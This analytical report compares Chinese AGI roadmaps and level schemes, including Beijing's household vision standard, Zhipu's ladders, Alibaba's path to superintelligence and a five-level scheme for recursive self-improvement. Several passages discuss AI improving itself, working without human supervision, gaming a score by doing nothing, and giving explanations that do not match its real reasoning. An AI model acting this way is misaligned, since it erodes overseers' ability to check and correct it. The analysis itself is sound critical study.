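On 27 May 2026, Beijing's market regulator issued DB11/T 2520—2026, a voluntary standard for testing how well an AGI system understands what it sees in a home. It came into force on 1 September. BIGAI drafted it with nine other organisations, including Peking University, the speech technology company iFlytek, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE and a subsidiary of Alibaba.

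The standard defines AGI as AI that learns and generalises efficiently and can, in a complex and changing environment, set itself tasks that nobody defined in advance and complete them. The tests are much narrower than this definition and cover eight kinds of visual understanding, such as recognising objects, following events and inferring people's intentions and emotions. The standard has no pass mark, so a tester can't use it to declare a system AGI.

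**The generalisation score.** The tester chooses several categories of task and generates a number of tasks in each, some useful in a home and some irrelevant. The system's accuracy in a category is the share of tasks that it handles correctly, either by completing a useful one or by ignoring an irrelevant one. The overall score is

generalisation = μ − λσ

where μ is the mean accuracy across the categories, σ is the standard deviation (a measure of how much the accuracies vary) and λ is the weight of the penalty for uneven performance. The standard suggests a λ between 0.5 and 2.

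An annex gives results for two unnamed models and for human children on the same eight activities as the household study.

| Task | Children | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packing a suitcase | 52% | 55% | 5% |
| Understanding buttons | 74% | 40% | 33% |
| Tidying a table | 69% | 30% | 13% |
| Choosing gifts | 57% | 29% | 34% |
| Sorting and counting | 70% | 33% | 27% |
| Building with blocks | 74% | 13% | 20% |
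| Cleaning a room | 50% | 24% | 15% |
| Jigsaw puzzles | 88% | 15% | 16% |
| Mean (μ) | 66.8% | 29.9% | 20.4% |
| Standard deviation (σ) | 12.1 | 12.7 | 9.5 |
| Score with λ = 1 | 0.547 | 0.172 | 0.108 |

For Model 1, the calculation is 0.299 − 0.127 = 0.172. The annex gives scores only for the two models, so the children's score of 0.547 is a new calculation from their results with the same formula.

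The children's results cast doubt on the assumption that people find these tasks easy. They cleaned rooms with only 50% success and were slightly worse than Model 1 at packing a suitcase. Their results can't be added directly to the website's ranking because the tasks or the marking probably differed. The best of the 17 models there scored 12.38 for packing, far below Model 1's 55%.

The choice of λ makes a large difference to the scores. With λ = 2, the children would score 0.426 and Model 1 would score 0.045. The children's score would go from about three times Model 1's to more than nine times, without any change in performance. A score reported without λ therefore gives very little information.

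The penalty can also lower a model's score when the model improves. If Model 1 improved at packing from 55% to 75% and stayed the same at everything else, its mean would rise to 32.4%, but its score would fall from 0.172 to 0.142 because its results would be more uneven. The original Tong Test has the opposite bias, since it gives an agent the highest level it reaches in each dimension and doesn't count its failures.

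Counting ignored tasks as successes also lets a system score well by doing nothing. If half the tasks in every category were irrelevant, a system that never acts would be right half the time in each category, with no variation, and would score 0.5 whatever the value of λ. That is almost as high as the children's score and far higher than either model's. The standard does not fix the share of irrelevant tasks, so two testers could give the same system very different scores.

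**The score for self-generated tasks.** Here the system gets no instructions and decides for itself what to do in the time available. Its score is

self-generation = α × relevance + (1 − α) × coverage

where α is a weight that the standard suggests setting at 0.5. Coverage is the number of types of task that the system completed divided by the number of types in the test. To measure relevance, the tester first draws up a list of household needs, such as cleaning and safety, with weights that add up to 1. A language model converts the description of each task and each need into a list of numbers, so that software can calculate how similar they are. The relevance of a task is its weighted average similarity to all the needs, and the system's relevance is the average over all its tasks.

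Averaging a task's similarity to every need favours vague tasks. Suppose there are five equally important needs. A task that matches one perfectly and has a similarity of 0.2 to each of the others gets a relevance of 0.36, while "do some housework", with a similarity of 0.6 to all five, gets 0.6. Using only each task's similarity to its closest need would avoid this.

Comparing descriptions is also a poor way to tell whether a task is a good idea. "Give the child the scissors" and "keep the scissors away from the child" share most of their words, and a language model may well judge them similar. Coverage doesn't solve this, because it counts types of task and not their consequences. The annex includes no example of the self-generation score, so it doesn't show how either problem affects the score in practice.

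### Scores without levels

The standard has no counterpart to the Tong Test's V-system, and its relevance score is the closest it comes to grading values. It includes knowledge of social norms under visual common sense, but knowing a norm is different from valuing it, and NormAct shows that models don't reliably act on the norms they know. The household study has no separate value score either. Two of its tidying exercises give the model no instructions, which is the kind of situation the Tong Test uses to reveal values, but the results are reported only as part of the general tidying score.

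BIGAI's list of updates includes no other Tong Test standard. A second standard could define the levels. Until one does, a tester who follows the Beijing standard will get two numbers but no way to convert them into a level from L1 to L5.

The comparison with children's ages has the same gap, since the website's ranking gives no model an age. TongTong has been given an age but is not among the 17 ranked models. BIGAI's brochure puts TongTong's latest rating at the level of a five- or six-year-old. It says this is based on many comparative tests but gives no results. The first rating is also uncertain, because Global Times reported it as two or three years old rather than three or four.

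To justify assigning an agent an age, BIGAI would need to publish results for children of each age on the same tasks. The annex does not give the ages or number of the children tested. Model 1's results are also too uneven to match a single age, since it packs a suitcase as well as the children do but scores 15% on jigsaws, compared with their 88%.

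## How has Zhipu described the steps to AGI?

Zhipu has set out three main AGI level schemes in under two years. The first ranked abilities, the second drew on human thinking, and the third ranks the kinds of work the company hopes to sell. Zhipu began as a spin-off from Tsinghua University in 2019 and develops the GLM language models. It also uses the names Z.ai and Knowledge Atlas, and it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

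### Five levels in answer to OpenAI

Zhang Fan, Zhipu's chief operating officer, presented the first ladder at an industry conference in December 2024, five months after OpenAI's levels became public. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (2024) published an edited text of the talk, in which Zhang mentioned OpenAI's levels and then gave Zhipu's own view.

The first level is language, where Zhang thought Zhipu's models were already very good and could more or less pass the Turing test. The second is solving complex problems. Zhang's example was OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which he compared to a person switching from quick intuition to slow, deliberate thought. The third is using tools, either by requesting data from other software or by operating the screen of a phone, computer or car as a person would. The fourth is self-learning. The fifth is surpassing humans, with AI able to investigate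 the laws of science and the origin of the world. Zhang said this level did not yet have a very clear definition.

The first three levels closely match OpenAI's chatbots, reasoners and agents. Zhipu then adds self-learning, puts scientific discovery last and leaves out OpenAI's final stage, in which AI does the work of an entire organisation. Zhang argued for self-learning on the grounds that models improve as people label data for them, for instance by marking which answers are right, but that a model as intelligent as its labellers needs another source of knowledge. This argument is weaker for tasks that a computer can mark, such as writing a program that either works or doesn't, and Zhipu later built its plans around such tasks.

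Zhang's argument implies that a system reaches human intelligence at about the fourth level, where he also began to discuss artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds human ability. But he did not say at which level a system becomes AGI.

Zhang explained the levels with examples and, apart from the Turing test, gave no tests for them. The third level, tool use, does not distinguish between a model that looks up the weather through another program and an agent that completes dozens of steps across several apps. Zhipu offered both abilities. Zhang also saw at least some progress on all of the first four levels, so a developer could evidently work on several at once. He mentioned safety only in passing, when he described early progress on "super alignment", the problem of keeping AI that is more capable than people in line with what people want.

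### Layers of human thinking

Around the time of its listing, Zhipu grouped its models by three human faculties, deep thinking, cognition and tool use, without ranking the faculties. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, described something closer to a sequence of steps at a Beijing summit on 10 January 2026. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) includes an abridged translation of his talk.

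Tang compared the history of language models with the education of a child, who first reads books and memorises knowledge, then gradually learns to reason. He said people are still much better than models at combining sight, sound and touch, at remembering and continuing to learn, and at reflecting on themselves. He placed self-awareness beyond these abilities, and said consciousness might one day follow. Tang spoke of five layers of thinking, but the translation does not number them. They may be memorising, reasoning, self-reflection with self-learning, self-awareness and consciousness.

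Tang describes memory in the most detail. People have short-term, working and long-term memory, and he adds a fourth level, the knowledge that humanity has recorded. He doubts that something he knows counts as knowledge if it never reaches a source like Wikipedia, because it may be lost within a hundred years. He wants models to have all four levels.

BIGAI also models its stages on a child, but its virtual child starts by picking up toys, while Tang's starts with books. Tang thinks AI must combine information from several senses and complete long tasks on phones and computers before it can have a body and enter the physical world.

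He proposed no tests for the layers and did not include safety among them. His description of self-awareness does suggest a test, since he wants an AI to explain why it produced something, what it is and what its goals are. However, a model can give a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how it reached its answer, so an examiner would need independent evidence of what happened inside the model.

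Tang also said that an AI able to complete long tasks would have achieved an "occupation" (工种). This was a side remark in a talk about the mind, but Zhipu's next ladder consists largely of occupations.

### A ladder of things to sell

The change was visible by March 2026 in Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*. Zhipu expected AI to move from "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program loosely and the model writes it, to engineering whole projects. Next would come digital engineers that plan and improve their own work, and then very long tasks. But elsewhere in the announcement, Zhipu said it had already made the first of these moves in 2025, and it described its AI as a digital engineer. Without a test for each stage, the company could present the same stage as both already reached and still to come.

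Zhipu set out its current steps to AGI on 31 August 2026, in its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Each step has a product, and each step after the first also has a threshold that a model must cross to reach it.

| Stage | What the customer gets | Threshold for reaching it | Zhipu's rough market estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | A single response | – | $100 billion |
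| Coding | Code that runs | Verifiable results | $500 billion |
| Agent | A completed chain of steps, including the use of tools | Long-term planning and recovery from errors | – |
| Co-work | Work that a professional can review | Enough reliability that professionals will review the work instead of redoing it | $5 trillion |
| Autonomous AI | Continuous work on long-term goals without human supervision | The ability to judge whether its own output is correct | – |

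The market estimates are based on the size of existing markets, such as spending on software development, so they are not evidence of what any model can do. Zhipu warned investors not to rely on the estimates.

Zhipu says that models can only climb the stages in order, and bases this on the feedback that code provides. Code either runs or fails, so a developer can reward a model for success without asking a person to mark every answer. As an example, Tang had said in January that after Zhipu released GLM-4.5 in July 2025, users found that it could not build a playable version of the game Plants vs. Zombies from a single prompt. Zhipu then collected many programming environments and trained its models in them. Longer programming tasks also teach a model to plan, use tools and correct its mistakes, and Zhipu says these skills carried over to cybersecurity.

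This is a good reason to start with code, but it doesn't show that every developer must. Zhipu has not followed the order strictly. In 2024, Zhang was already describing agents that operated phones, and GLM-4.5 combined coding, agent and reasoning abilities in one release. Zhipu could reply that its early agents failed too often to count, but the ladder doesn't specify how often an agent can fail and still count.

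Zhipu's progress also varies by field. In August it placed itself between the Coding and Co-work stages. It said coding was finished, cybersecurity was on trial as Co-work and legal work was at an early stage. One model can therefore be at different stages in different professions, and Zhipu has no rule for combining them into a single level. Its accounts give little indication of its progress because they do not divide revenue by stage. In the first half of 2026, 86.5% of revenue came from the platform through which customers call its models, which they can use for chat, coding or agents.

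Zhipu's thresholds are closer to tests than anything in the earlier ladders. To test Co-work, an examiner could give lawyers 100 contracts drafted by a model and count how many they only corrected and how many they rewrote. But Zhipu sets no pass mark, so "reliable" could mean that 60 of the contracts needed only corrections, or that 95 did.

Zhipu declared the coding stage "fully traversed" in its review of the first half of 2026, when its newest model was GLM-5.2. It also reported that GLM-5.3, released in August, had a completion rate more than 50% higher than GLM-5.2's in the company's own test of real-world coding. A completion rate can't exceed 100%, so GLM-5.2 must have completed less than 67% of the tasks in that test. Zhipu apparently considers the stage finished once a model can deliver whole projects, even if it often fails to.

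Zhipu's best evidence from outside the company concerns cybersecurity. By the end of June, Zhipu and several security teams had found 2,436 software vulnerabilities in 269 projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity. The oldest had gone unnoticed for more than 20 years. Zhipu submits its findings to national databases, where others can confirm them, and acknowledges that this earns more trust than its self-reported benchmark scores. However, the count leaves out false alarms and the hours experts spent checking. Both matter for Co-work, because a professional who has to check too many false alarms may prefer to do the job alone.

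**What does the formula add?** Zhipu links the ladder to a formula that it first set out at the start of 2026:

AGI commercial value = upper bound of intelligence × token consumption scale

Tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The "upper bound of intelligence" determines which tasks a model can handle and how much each token is worth, but Zhipu gives no unit for it. Zhipu could use the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, on which GLM models rose from 32 to 60 in about 11 months. By that measure, a token from the latest model would be worth less than twice as much as one from the model about 11 months earlier. Yet Zhipu says that tokens spent on fixing a vulnerability can be worth several orders of magnitude more than the same number spent on casual chat. Zhipu could instead define intelligence as the average value of a token. The formula would then be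 true by definition, since value per token multiplied by the number of tokens always equals total value. The formula does not help place a model on the ladder under either definition.

In the interim announcement, Zhipu also defines AGI as the sum of all human intelligence, and says it should eventually be able to produce original knowledge on a par with the theory of relativity. This is closer to what DeepMind's researchers now call superintelligence than to Legg's definition, which covers only what people can typically do. None of the five stages requires AGI in this sense. An AI could reach the top stage by running a company's computer systems unsupervised for years, without discovering anything.

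### What moved between the ladders

| Ability | December 2024 | January 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Level 1 | Part of memorising knowledge | Chat |
| Reasoning | Level 2 | Follows memorising | No stage of its own |
| Coding | No level | Not a layer | Second stage |
| Using tools | Level 3 | Not a layer | Agent |
| Self-learning | Level 4 | Grouped with self-reflection | A training method |
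| Original science | Level 5 | Not a layer | Part of the definition of AGI |
| Professional work | No level | A result of completing long tasks | Co-work |

The August ladder replaces the most ambitious stages of the 2024 ladder, self-learning and original science, with coding and professional work, which customers will pay for. Zhipu's business changed in the same direction. The platform's share of revenue rose from 15.2% in the first half of 2025 to 86.5% a year later, and coding became the main source of income. The August ladder was aimed at investors, but this explains only part of the change, because Zhang's 2024 talk was also about commercial uses of AI.

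The new levels are easier to check, since a customer can judge a finished piece of work more readily than a faculty such as self-awareness. But they are a worse measure of generality, because a developer can reach most of them by doing one kind of work well. Zhipu has advanced through them mainly by working on software. Like BIGAI, Zhipu has drawn up a scheme that favours what it was already building.

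### Safety and self-improvement

Safety is not a stage or threshold in any of the three ladders, but it is more prominent in the "Touch High" plan, which Tang announced in a letter to employees in July 2026. TechNode listed the plan's four priorities as long tasks, systems of autonomous agents, "fully self-training" and "extreme safety governance". The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan* describes the last as constraints that grow with the models' abilities. The plan also puts AGI research ahead of short-term commercial returns, a different emphasis from the results announcement a month later. The letter contained a much shorter ladder too, in which AI moves from perceiving to understanding and reasoning, and then to AGI.

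Tang called mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model reaches its decisions, a major direction for safety research. It might also provide the evidence needed for his self-awareness layer, because researchers could compare a model's explanation of its behaviour with what happened inside it.

The fourth level from Zhipu's 2024 scheme has become self-training. In Zhipu's current method, one model produces material and another reviews it. Software then runs the results, and people make spot checks. Other AI agents turn real professional work into practice environments for the next model. An agent based on GLM-5.3 also helped engineers triple the performance of the system that runs a smaller GLM model. Zhipu calls this an early form of recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI system improves itself or builds its successors, and the improved version does so again. It adds that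 many engineers are still involved.

Zhipu expects the quality of its training data to depend on how well its models can check their own work, an ability that is also the threshold for Autonomous AI, the top level of its scheme. If the model that writes an answer and the model that reviews it make the same mistake, the error can pass into the next generation of models. When the answer is code, running it will catch some of these errors, but a legal opinion has no equivalent check.

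A model would meet the threshold for Autonomous AI if it wrote a working program to break into a hospital's computers and judged the program correct. Zhipu handles the risk of dangerous work separately from its levels. It gives only verified researchers access to its models' most sensitive cybersecurity abilities, and outside teams assess its models before it releases them for anyone to download. It also promises that people will keep the final judgement of capabilities and risks, and that outside institutions will carry out independent evaluations.

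This promise is compatible with AI that works unsupervised, provided people assess each model before they let it work alone. Self-training makes the promise harder to keep, because assessors would have to judge a model whose data and practice environments came largely from other models. Li (2026), in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, reported in November that Tang regards RSI as a critical path to AGI but also sees it as a source of new risks for human oversight. Zhipu says its next step is to build and check training environments more autonomously, and its ladder has no stage at which a failed safety assessment would stop that work.

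## What roadmaps have other Chinese AI companies presented?

Alibaba's roadmap goes beyond AGI to artificial superintelligence. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented it on 24 September 2025 at the Apsara Conference, Alibaba Cloud's annual event in Hangzhou. A year earlier, he had predicted that AI would permeate the digital world, take it over and change the physical world. In the 2025 speech, he developed similar predictions into three named stages. In *AI Prophecy from Hangzhou*, the blogger afraw (2025) described the speech as the first time a major Chinese technology company had seriously preached superintelligence. Chinese executives had usually preferred to discuss AI's practical uses.

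### Alibaba's three stages

Wu described each stage by what AI does in relation to people, according to the full transcript in Geopolitechs' *Alibaba CEO*.

In the first stage, "emergence of intelligence", AI learns from humans. The internet had put nearly all of humanity's knowledge into digital form, and models trained on it learned to converse, answer questions and reason in several steps.

In the second stage, "autonomous action", AI assists humans. A person sets a goal, and the AI breaks it into steps, uses or makes tools, and acts on the digital and physical worlds. Wu said AI had already reached this stage, although agents mostly handled short, standard tasks. He expected coding to extend what these agents could do, because an agent that can write and test its own software can work like a team of engineers. Wu treats coding as a skill that agents need within this stage and a necessary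 step towards AGI, whereas Zhipu later made it a separate stage.

In the third, "self-iteration", AI surpasses humans. Wu thinks this requires raw data from the physical world, because AI now learns about most subjects from summaries that people have written. In his example of a car company planning next year's model, an AI that reads customer surveys gets second-hand opinions, but one with all the data from the vehicles themselves might design a far better car than any human team. He thinks it also requires self-learning, in which models would build their own training infrastructure, improve their data, redesign their architecture and keep adjusting themselves in response to each interaction.

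These descriptions overlap. A 2025 model had learned from human text, could assist a programmer and was better at competition mathematics than almost everyone, so it partly fit the descriptions of all three stages. Wu's two requirements for the third stage distinguish the stages better, but he did not say how much raw data or self-learning would be enough.

He attached no safety condition to any stage either. He said he was optimistic about people living alongside superintelligence and imagined each person having the equivalent of 100 computer chips working for them.

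### Why AGI is not the goal

Wu defines AGI as a system with general cognitive abilities like a human's, and calls it "a new beginning". He sees its purpose as freeing people from 80% of routine work. He expects superintelligence to do what people cannot, such as finding new medicines and materials faster than any human team could.

It is hard to tell where AGI falls on Alibaba's roadmap, because none of the three stages in the September speech is called AGI. Six weeks later, at a conference in Wuzhen, Wu listed the stages as intelligent emergence, AGI and ASI, as zhangxinyue (2025) reported for the business news site TMTPost. If AGI was just a new name for the second stage, AI had already reached AGI by September, yet Wu was then still describing AGI as inevitable. He more likely meant that the second stage leads to AGI. That reading makes the two lists compatible, but it means that some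 stage names describe what AI does during the stage and others describe what AI becomes by the end of it.

Wu offered the 80% figure only as an aim. To use it as a pass mark, Alibaba would need to define routine work, measure how many hours people spent on it in a baseline year and count how many of those hours AI had taken over.

The roadmap also sets a lower bar for superintelligence than DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI*, which requires it to outperform large organisations. Wu requires only that it surpass human cognition and improve itself, and he expects the third stage to produce an early form of it. Yicai Global's opinion article *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?* (2026) describes four routes from AGI to superintelligence: more computing power, new architectures, self-improvement and large teams of AI agents. Developers could follow all four at once, so a single sequence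 of stages might leave out much of the progress.

### From stages to data centres

Wu used the roadmap to argue for investment in computing power, which would be needed if every person, household and factory had many agents running day and night. He expected only five or six cloud platforms in the world to be large enough to supply it, and he wanted Alibaba's to be one of them. He confirmed a plan to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years, with more to follow, and predicted that the energy use of Alibaba Cloud's data centres would grow tenfold between 2022 and 2032.

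Alibaba (2025) presented this plan without the three stages in its own English account of the conference. It announced a "global AI roadmap" of investment, new data centres and new models, and did not mention superintelligence.

Alibaba's spending is roughly on schedule. It announced the plan in February 2025 and had spent 190 billion yuan by the end of June 2026, according to the reporter 叶 (2026) in *云栖观察｜阿里全栈AI攻坚之时*. That is half the money in a little under half the time. In September 2026, Wu set a new target of more than 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity by 2032. Goldman Sachs put the existing capacity at 5 to 6 gigawatts, so Alibaba would have to add more than 2 gigawatts a year. Outsiders can check these targets because they have amounts and dates, unlike the stages of intelligence they are supposed to make possible.

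### What changed in 2026

At the 2026 conference, Wu estimated that machines now do less than 3% as much thinking as humanity does, and predicted that they would eventually do 1,000 times as much. Yicai Global's *Alibaba CEO Says Machines Could Outthink Humans 1,000-Fold* (2026) covers the speech without mentioning the three stages.

The numbers in the speech are consistent. Going from 0.03 times human thinking to 1,000 times is growth of about 33,000-fold, which matches Wu's "tens of thousands of times". Machines would then do 1,000 times as much thinking as people, or 99.9% of the total, as Wu predicted. But volume is a poor measure of intelligence. A million chatbots writing birthday greetings might add more to the total than one system working on a proof. Measuring volume suits a company that sells computing power, because its sales depend on how much thinking customers buy.

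Wu kept the third stage and named recursive self-improvement as the concrete path to superintelligence, according to 李 (2026) in *为了1000倍于人类的机器思考，阿里准备做这三件事*. In Alibaba's main example, Qwen3.8-Max spent more than a month finding its own weaknesses, designing experiments and building training data without human involvement, completing 33 cycles. The new version scored 45 on the Artificial Analysis index, up from 40, according to an Alibaba release carried by LiveNews.co.nz, *Alibaba Unveils Roadmap on Full-Stack AI Strategy* (2026).

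This is evidence of self-learning, one of Wu's two requirements for the third stage, but it is weaker than it looks from the two scores, because Alibaba combined self-improvement with other training techniques and did not separate their effects. The run did little to meet the other requirement, collecting raw data from the physical world, because the model was working on its own training. By Wu's 2025 description, Alibaba had made progress towards the third stage without reaching it. The company plans models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as its next steps towards superintelligence.

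### StepFun, GigaAI and Li Auto

StepFun orders its roadmap by the kind of model it expects to build. It starts with single-modality models, which handle one type of material each, such as text, images or sound. Models that handle several types come next, followed by unified models that can both understand and generate all of them. The fourth stage is world models, which predict how a scene will change, including in response to an action, and the fifth is AGI.

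The reasoning behind this order is plausible. A model that can recognise a falling glass but can't depict it landing lacks part of what it needs to predict the fall. However, the roadmap lists types of model without specifying how well they must perform. A developer could build a unified model that is worse at everything than separate specialised ones, and it would still seem to count as a step forward. StepFun and Wu agree that AI has to learn about more than text, but StepFun puts world models before AGI, while Wu leaves most contact with the raw physical world until after AI has become a capable assistant.

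GigaAI, which develops world models, has divided that one step into five levels. Its vice president Mao Jiming presented them on 15 September 2026 at an industry seminar on robot perception, as reported in Gasgoo's *GIGAAI's Mao Jiming* (2026). The table applies them to a robot pushing a glass across a tabletop, an example added here.

| Level | What the model adds | The glass on the table |
|---|---|---|
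| L1 | Patterns learned from large amounts of video | Generates a believable film of a sliding glass |
| L2 | Actions and their effects | Predicts what a particular push will do |
| L3 | Geometry | Works out exactly where the glass is in three dimensions |
| L4 | Physics, including states that nobody can see | Allows for the weight of the glass and the friction beneath it |
| L5 | Operation in the real world, with continuous learning | Pushes real glasses and corrects its predictions |

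Mao considered L1 ready for sale but reportedly gave no test for any level. The order of the levels is also open to question, since a model could have much of L3 before L2. Software can, for example, reconstruct a room in three dimensions from photographs without any information about actions. L5 in this scheme does not mean AGI, as a warehouse robot might reach it and be unable to read a contract. The fifth level of Zhipu's 2024 scheme, by contrast, was AI that surpasses humans, so the labels L1 to L5 can't be compared across companies.

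A week after Mao's talk, Alibaba announced its own six-tier ladder for world models, developed with academic and industry partners. It also launched Happyworld Arena, an accompanying benchmarking platform that covers video generation, robotics and the reconstruction of spaces. Alibaba has done nothing similar for its three stages to superintelligence, where a good result is much harder to define than it is for a single technology.

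In December 2024, Li Xiang, the founder of the carmaker Li Auto, described three stages of AI based on its role in a person's life. AI first enhances a person's abilities, then becomes an assistant and finally joins the household as a "silicon-based" family member. Because the stages describe relationships, a system's stage depends partly on how much people trust it. Two equally capable systems could be at different stages if only one family lets its AI run the home. DeepMind's levels avoid this by ranking systems by their potential.

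### Companies that talk about a direction

Other Chinese developers have described where AI is heading without defining levels of progress. Caixin's *AI Industry at a Turning Point as Chatbots Hit Their Limits* (2026) reports that executives at the January 2026 Beijing summit, where Tang described his layers of thinking, said that chatbots were nearing their limits and that the industry should turn to agents. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, took this position. The change from chat to agents resembles part of OpenAI's ladder.

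Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, gave reasons to doubt that stages are useful. In the discussion transcribed in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, the moderator asked him what stood in the way of AI that teaches itself. Yao, who used to work at OpenAI, replied that it was already happening gradually, with chatbots adapting to their users and coding tools writing much of their own code. He thought the larger problem was that nobody had defined success, which might be a trading system that reliably makes money or a system that solves an old scientific mystery. This last point is a good objection to Alibaba's third stage, because Wu doesn't name a task that a self-learning system should be able to do.

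Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, also saw progress as steady. He said that ChatGPT had felt like a small step to developers and a huge one to the public. If he is right, some boundaries between stages may reflect when people notice a change more than any jump in ability. Lin was also more cautious than Wu about AI that acts on its own initiative. He worried more about models doing the wrong thing than saying it, and said they would need the right values as well as new abilities. He left Alibaba a few months later.

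Tang suggested replacing stages with a measure he called "intelligence efficiency", the gain in intelligence per unit of resources a developer puts in. This measure can conflict with Wu's volume of thinking. For example, a model that needs ten times as many computing steps to answer the same question is less efficient, but it might add more to the volume of thinking.

It is unclear whether MiniMax, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek have made AGI level schemes. Companies often present such schemes in a talk or a letter to staff, so the lack of a well-known one is weak evidence that none exists. None of the roadmaps described here adopts OpenAI's five levels unchanged, although Zhipu's 2024 scheme came close.

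### A product plan or a research bet?

| Roadmap | Stages are defined by | Pass marks | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, 2025 | What AI does in relation to people | None | Developers and cloud customers |
| StepFun | Type of model | None known | The AI industry |
| Li Auto, 2024 | Role in a person's life | None known | Car buyers and the public |
| GigaAI, 2026 | Component of a world model | None reported | Engineers working on cars and robots |
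| Zhipu, August 2026 | Type of work sold | Thresholds without numbers | Investors |

A sceptic could say that these are product plans with the word AGI added. Alibaba's speech is the clearest example. Right after describing the three stages, Wu said that large models would be the next operating system and cloud platforms the next computer. Alibaba sells both, and Wu wanted Qwen to become the "Android" of AI. The research firm Forrester noted that superintelligence might be distant, but that Alibaba's approach was practical and focused on infrastructure, platforms and expansion abroad.

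Alibaba's 190 billion yuan investment does not resolve this objection, because it doesn't prove that the company believes in its third stage. A cloud company that expected AI to stop improving at the second stage might build many of the same data centres. 叶 found that customers already want more computing power than Alibaba can supply, and Wu told investors in August 2026 that building data centres was the only way to gain market share quickly.

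A product plan can also contain a research bet, and publishing the plan lets other people see whether the bet was right. Wu bet that AI cannot surpass people in most fields until it has raw data from the physical world. He would be wrong if a model trained mainly on text designed better cars than the best human teams. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof does not refute him, because he had made an exception for mathematics, where people create all the knowledge and write it down. StepFun bet that unified multimodal models come before world models, and a good world model built without one would count against it. Zhipu bet on coding after what Tang called intense internal debates at the start of 2025, and its later revenue suggests that this was at least a good commercial decision.

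The reply works better for these individual predictions than for the ladders. A company can lose a bet only if it has said in advance what would count as losing, and Wu's claim about raw data comes closer to that than his three stages do. Alibaba renamed two of the stages within six weeks and was emphasising a different measure a year later. Readers also cannot use the roadmaps to tell whether Alibaba is ahead of StepFun, because the two companies could each complete a stage by building different things.

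## Can levels be defined by how far AI improves itself?

Alibaba calls its last stage "self-iteration", and Zhipu's Tang Jie sees recursive self-improvement as a critical path to AGI, but neither company has a way to measure a system's progress along that path. In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers proposed one. *The Last AI Built by Humans*, by Duan and colleagues, defines five levels by how much of the improvement process an AI system controls. The researchers come from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Tsinghua University, the technology company ByteDance, Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions, according to 爱范儿's *号称人类造的最后一个AI要来了，刷屏全网的RSI是什么* (2026). One of their motives is the rising cost of developing advanced models, which they hope self-improving AI could reduce, according to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*.

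### What makes self-improvement recursive?

A recommendation system that retrains every night on the day's clicks improves itself, but it doesn't get better at retraining. The blogger 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*, uses a coding agent to show when self-improvement becomes recursive. An agent that fixes more bugs than before has only become more capable. Its improvement starts to be recursive when it changes its tools, prompts and working methods so that its next attempt to rewrite itself goes better.

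The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea from Good to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Jürgen Schmidhuber. Yudkowsky defined recursive self-improvement in the 2000s as a growing capacity to improve. Schmidhuber proposed the "Gödel machine", a program that may rewrite any of its own code once it has proved that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are almost never available for real software, so today's researchers let the system try a change and keep it if test scores rise. How well this works depends on the tests.

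*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives a formal definition. In simplified notation, the first two parts are

π_{t+1} = A_{B_t}(π_t, E_{t+1})

B_{t+1} = U_t(B_t)

Here, π is the system's policy (how it behaves), E is new experience, and A is the learning process. B is the system's "inductive bias", the built-in assumptions and settings that determine what it learns from a given experience, and U is the procedure for changing B. A student updates π by doing exercises and changes B by switching from rereading notes to testing herself. The definition also requires the system to revise U and use the revised version in later rounds. For the student, revising U would mean finding a better way to choose between study methods.

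*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a self-improving system can include people, several AI agents and automated tests, not just a single AI editing its own code, provided each cycle adds to the capacity for further improvement. AI doing a larger share of the work is not enough to show that this is happening. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, yet Anthropic said it had not reached recursive self-improvement.

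### Five levels of control

Duan and colleagues rank systems by which decisions about its own improvement the AI makes. The table adds the example of a model that is weak at geometry. The third column follows from the order in which the AI takes over decisions.

| Level | What the AI takes over | What people still decide | The model that is weak at geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carrying out improvements | What is wrong and how to fix it | Runs the extra training that engineers designed |
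| 2 | Diagnosing weaknesses and choosing remedies | What the model learns from | Finds the weakness and chooses training over a new prompt |
| 3 | Choosing what to learn from | How it adapts once in use | Writes problems of the kind it gets wrong and trains on them |
| 4 | Adapting after deployment | How the improvement process itself works | Notices that architects keep correcting its angles and adjusts |
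| 5 | Redesigning the improvement process | Objectives, tests, resources and releases, if they keep these powers | Changes how it looks for weaknesses, and its successor uses the new method |

A system's level depends on who made the decisions about improving it, not on which parts of it changed. A model's weights can change at Level 1 if engineers planned the training run, and they can stay the same at Level 5 if the AI redesigns its improvement process entirely in ordinary code. The same goes for prompts and tools. To assign a level, an examiner therefore needs a record of who made each decision, because comparing the system before and after won't show this.

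*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) explains the distinction that Duan and colleagues draw between "structural" and "effective" Level 5, the top level. Structural Level 5 means that the AI has changed the improvement mechanism and that later versions inherit and use the change, even if each version is worse than the last. Effective Level 5 also requires evidence, from an independent assessment with comparable budgets, that the later versions are better.

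### An agent that rewrites its own training code

Suppose a company gives a coding agent access to the program that trains it. The description "it rewrites its own training code" fits almost every level, though it sounds like the highest one.

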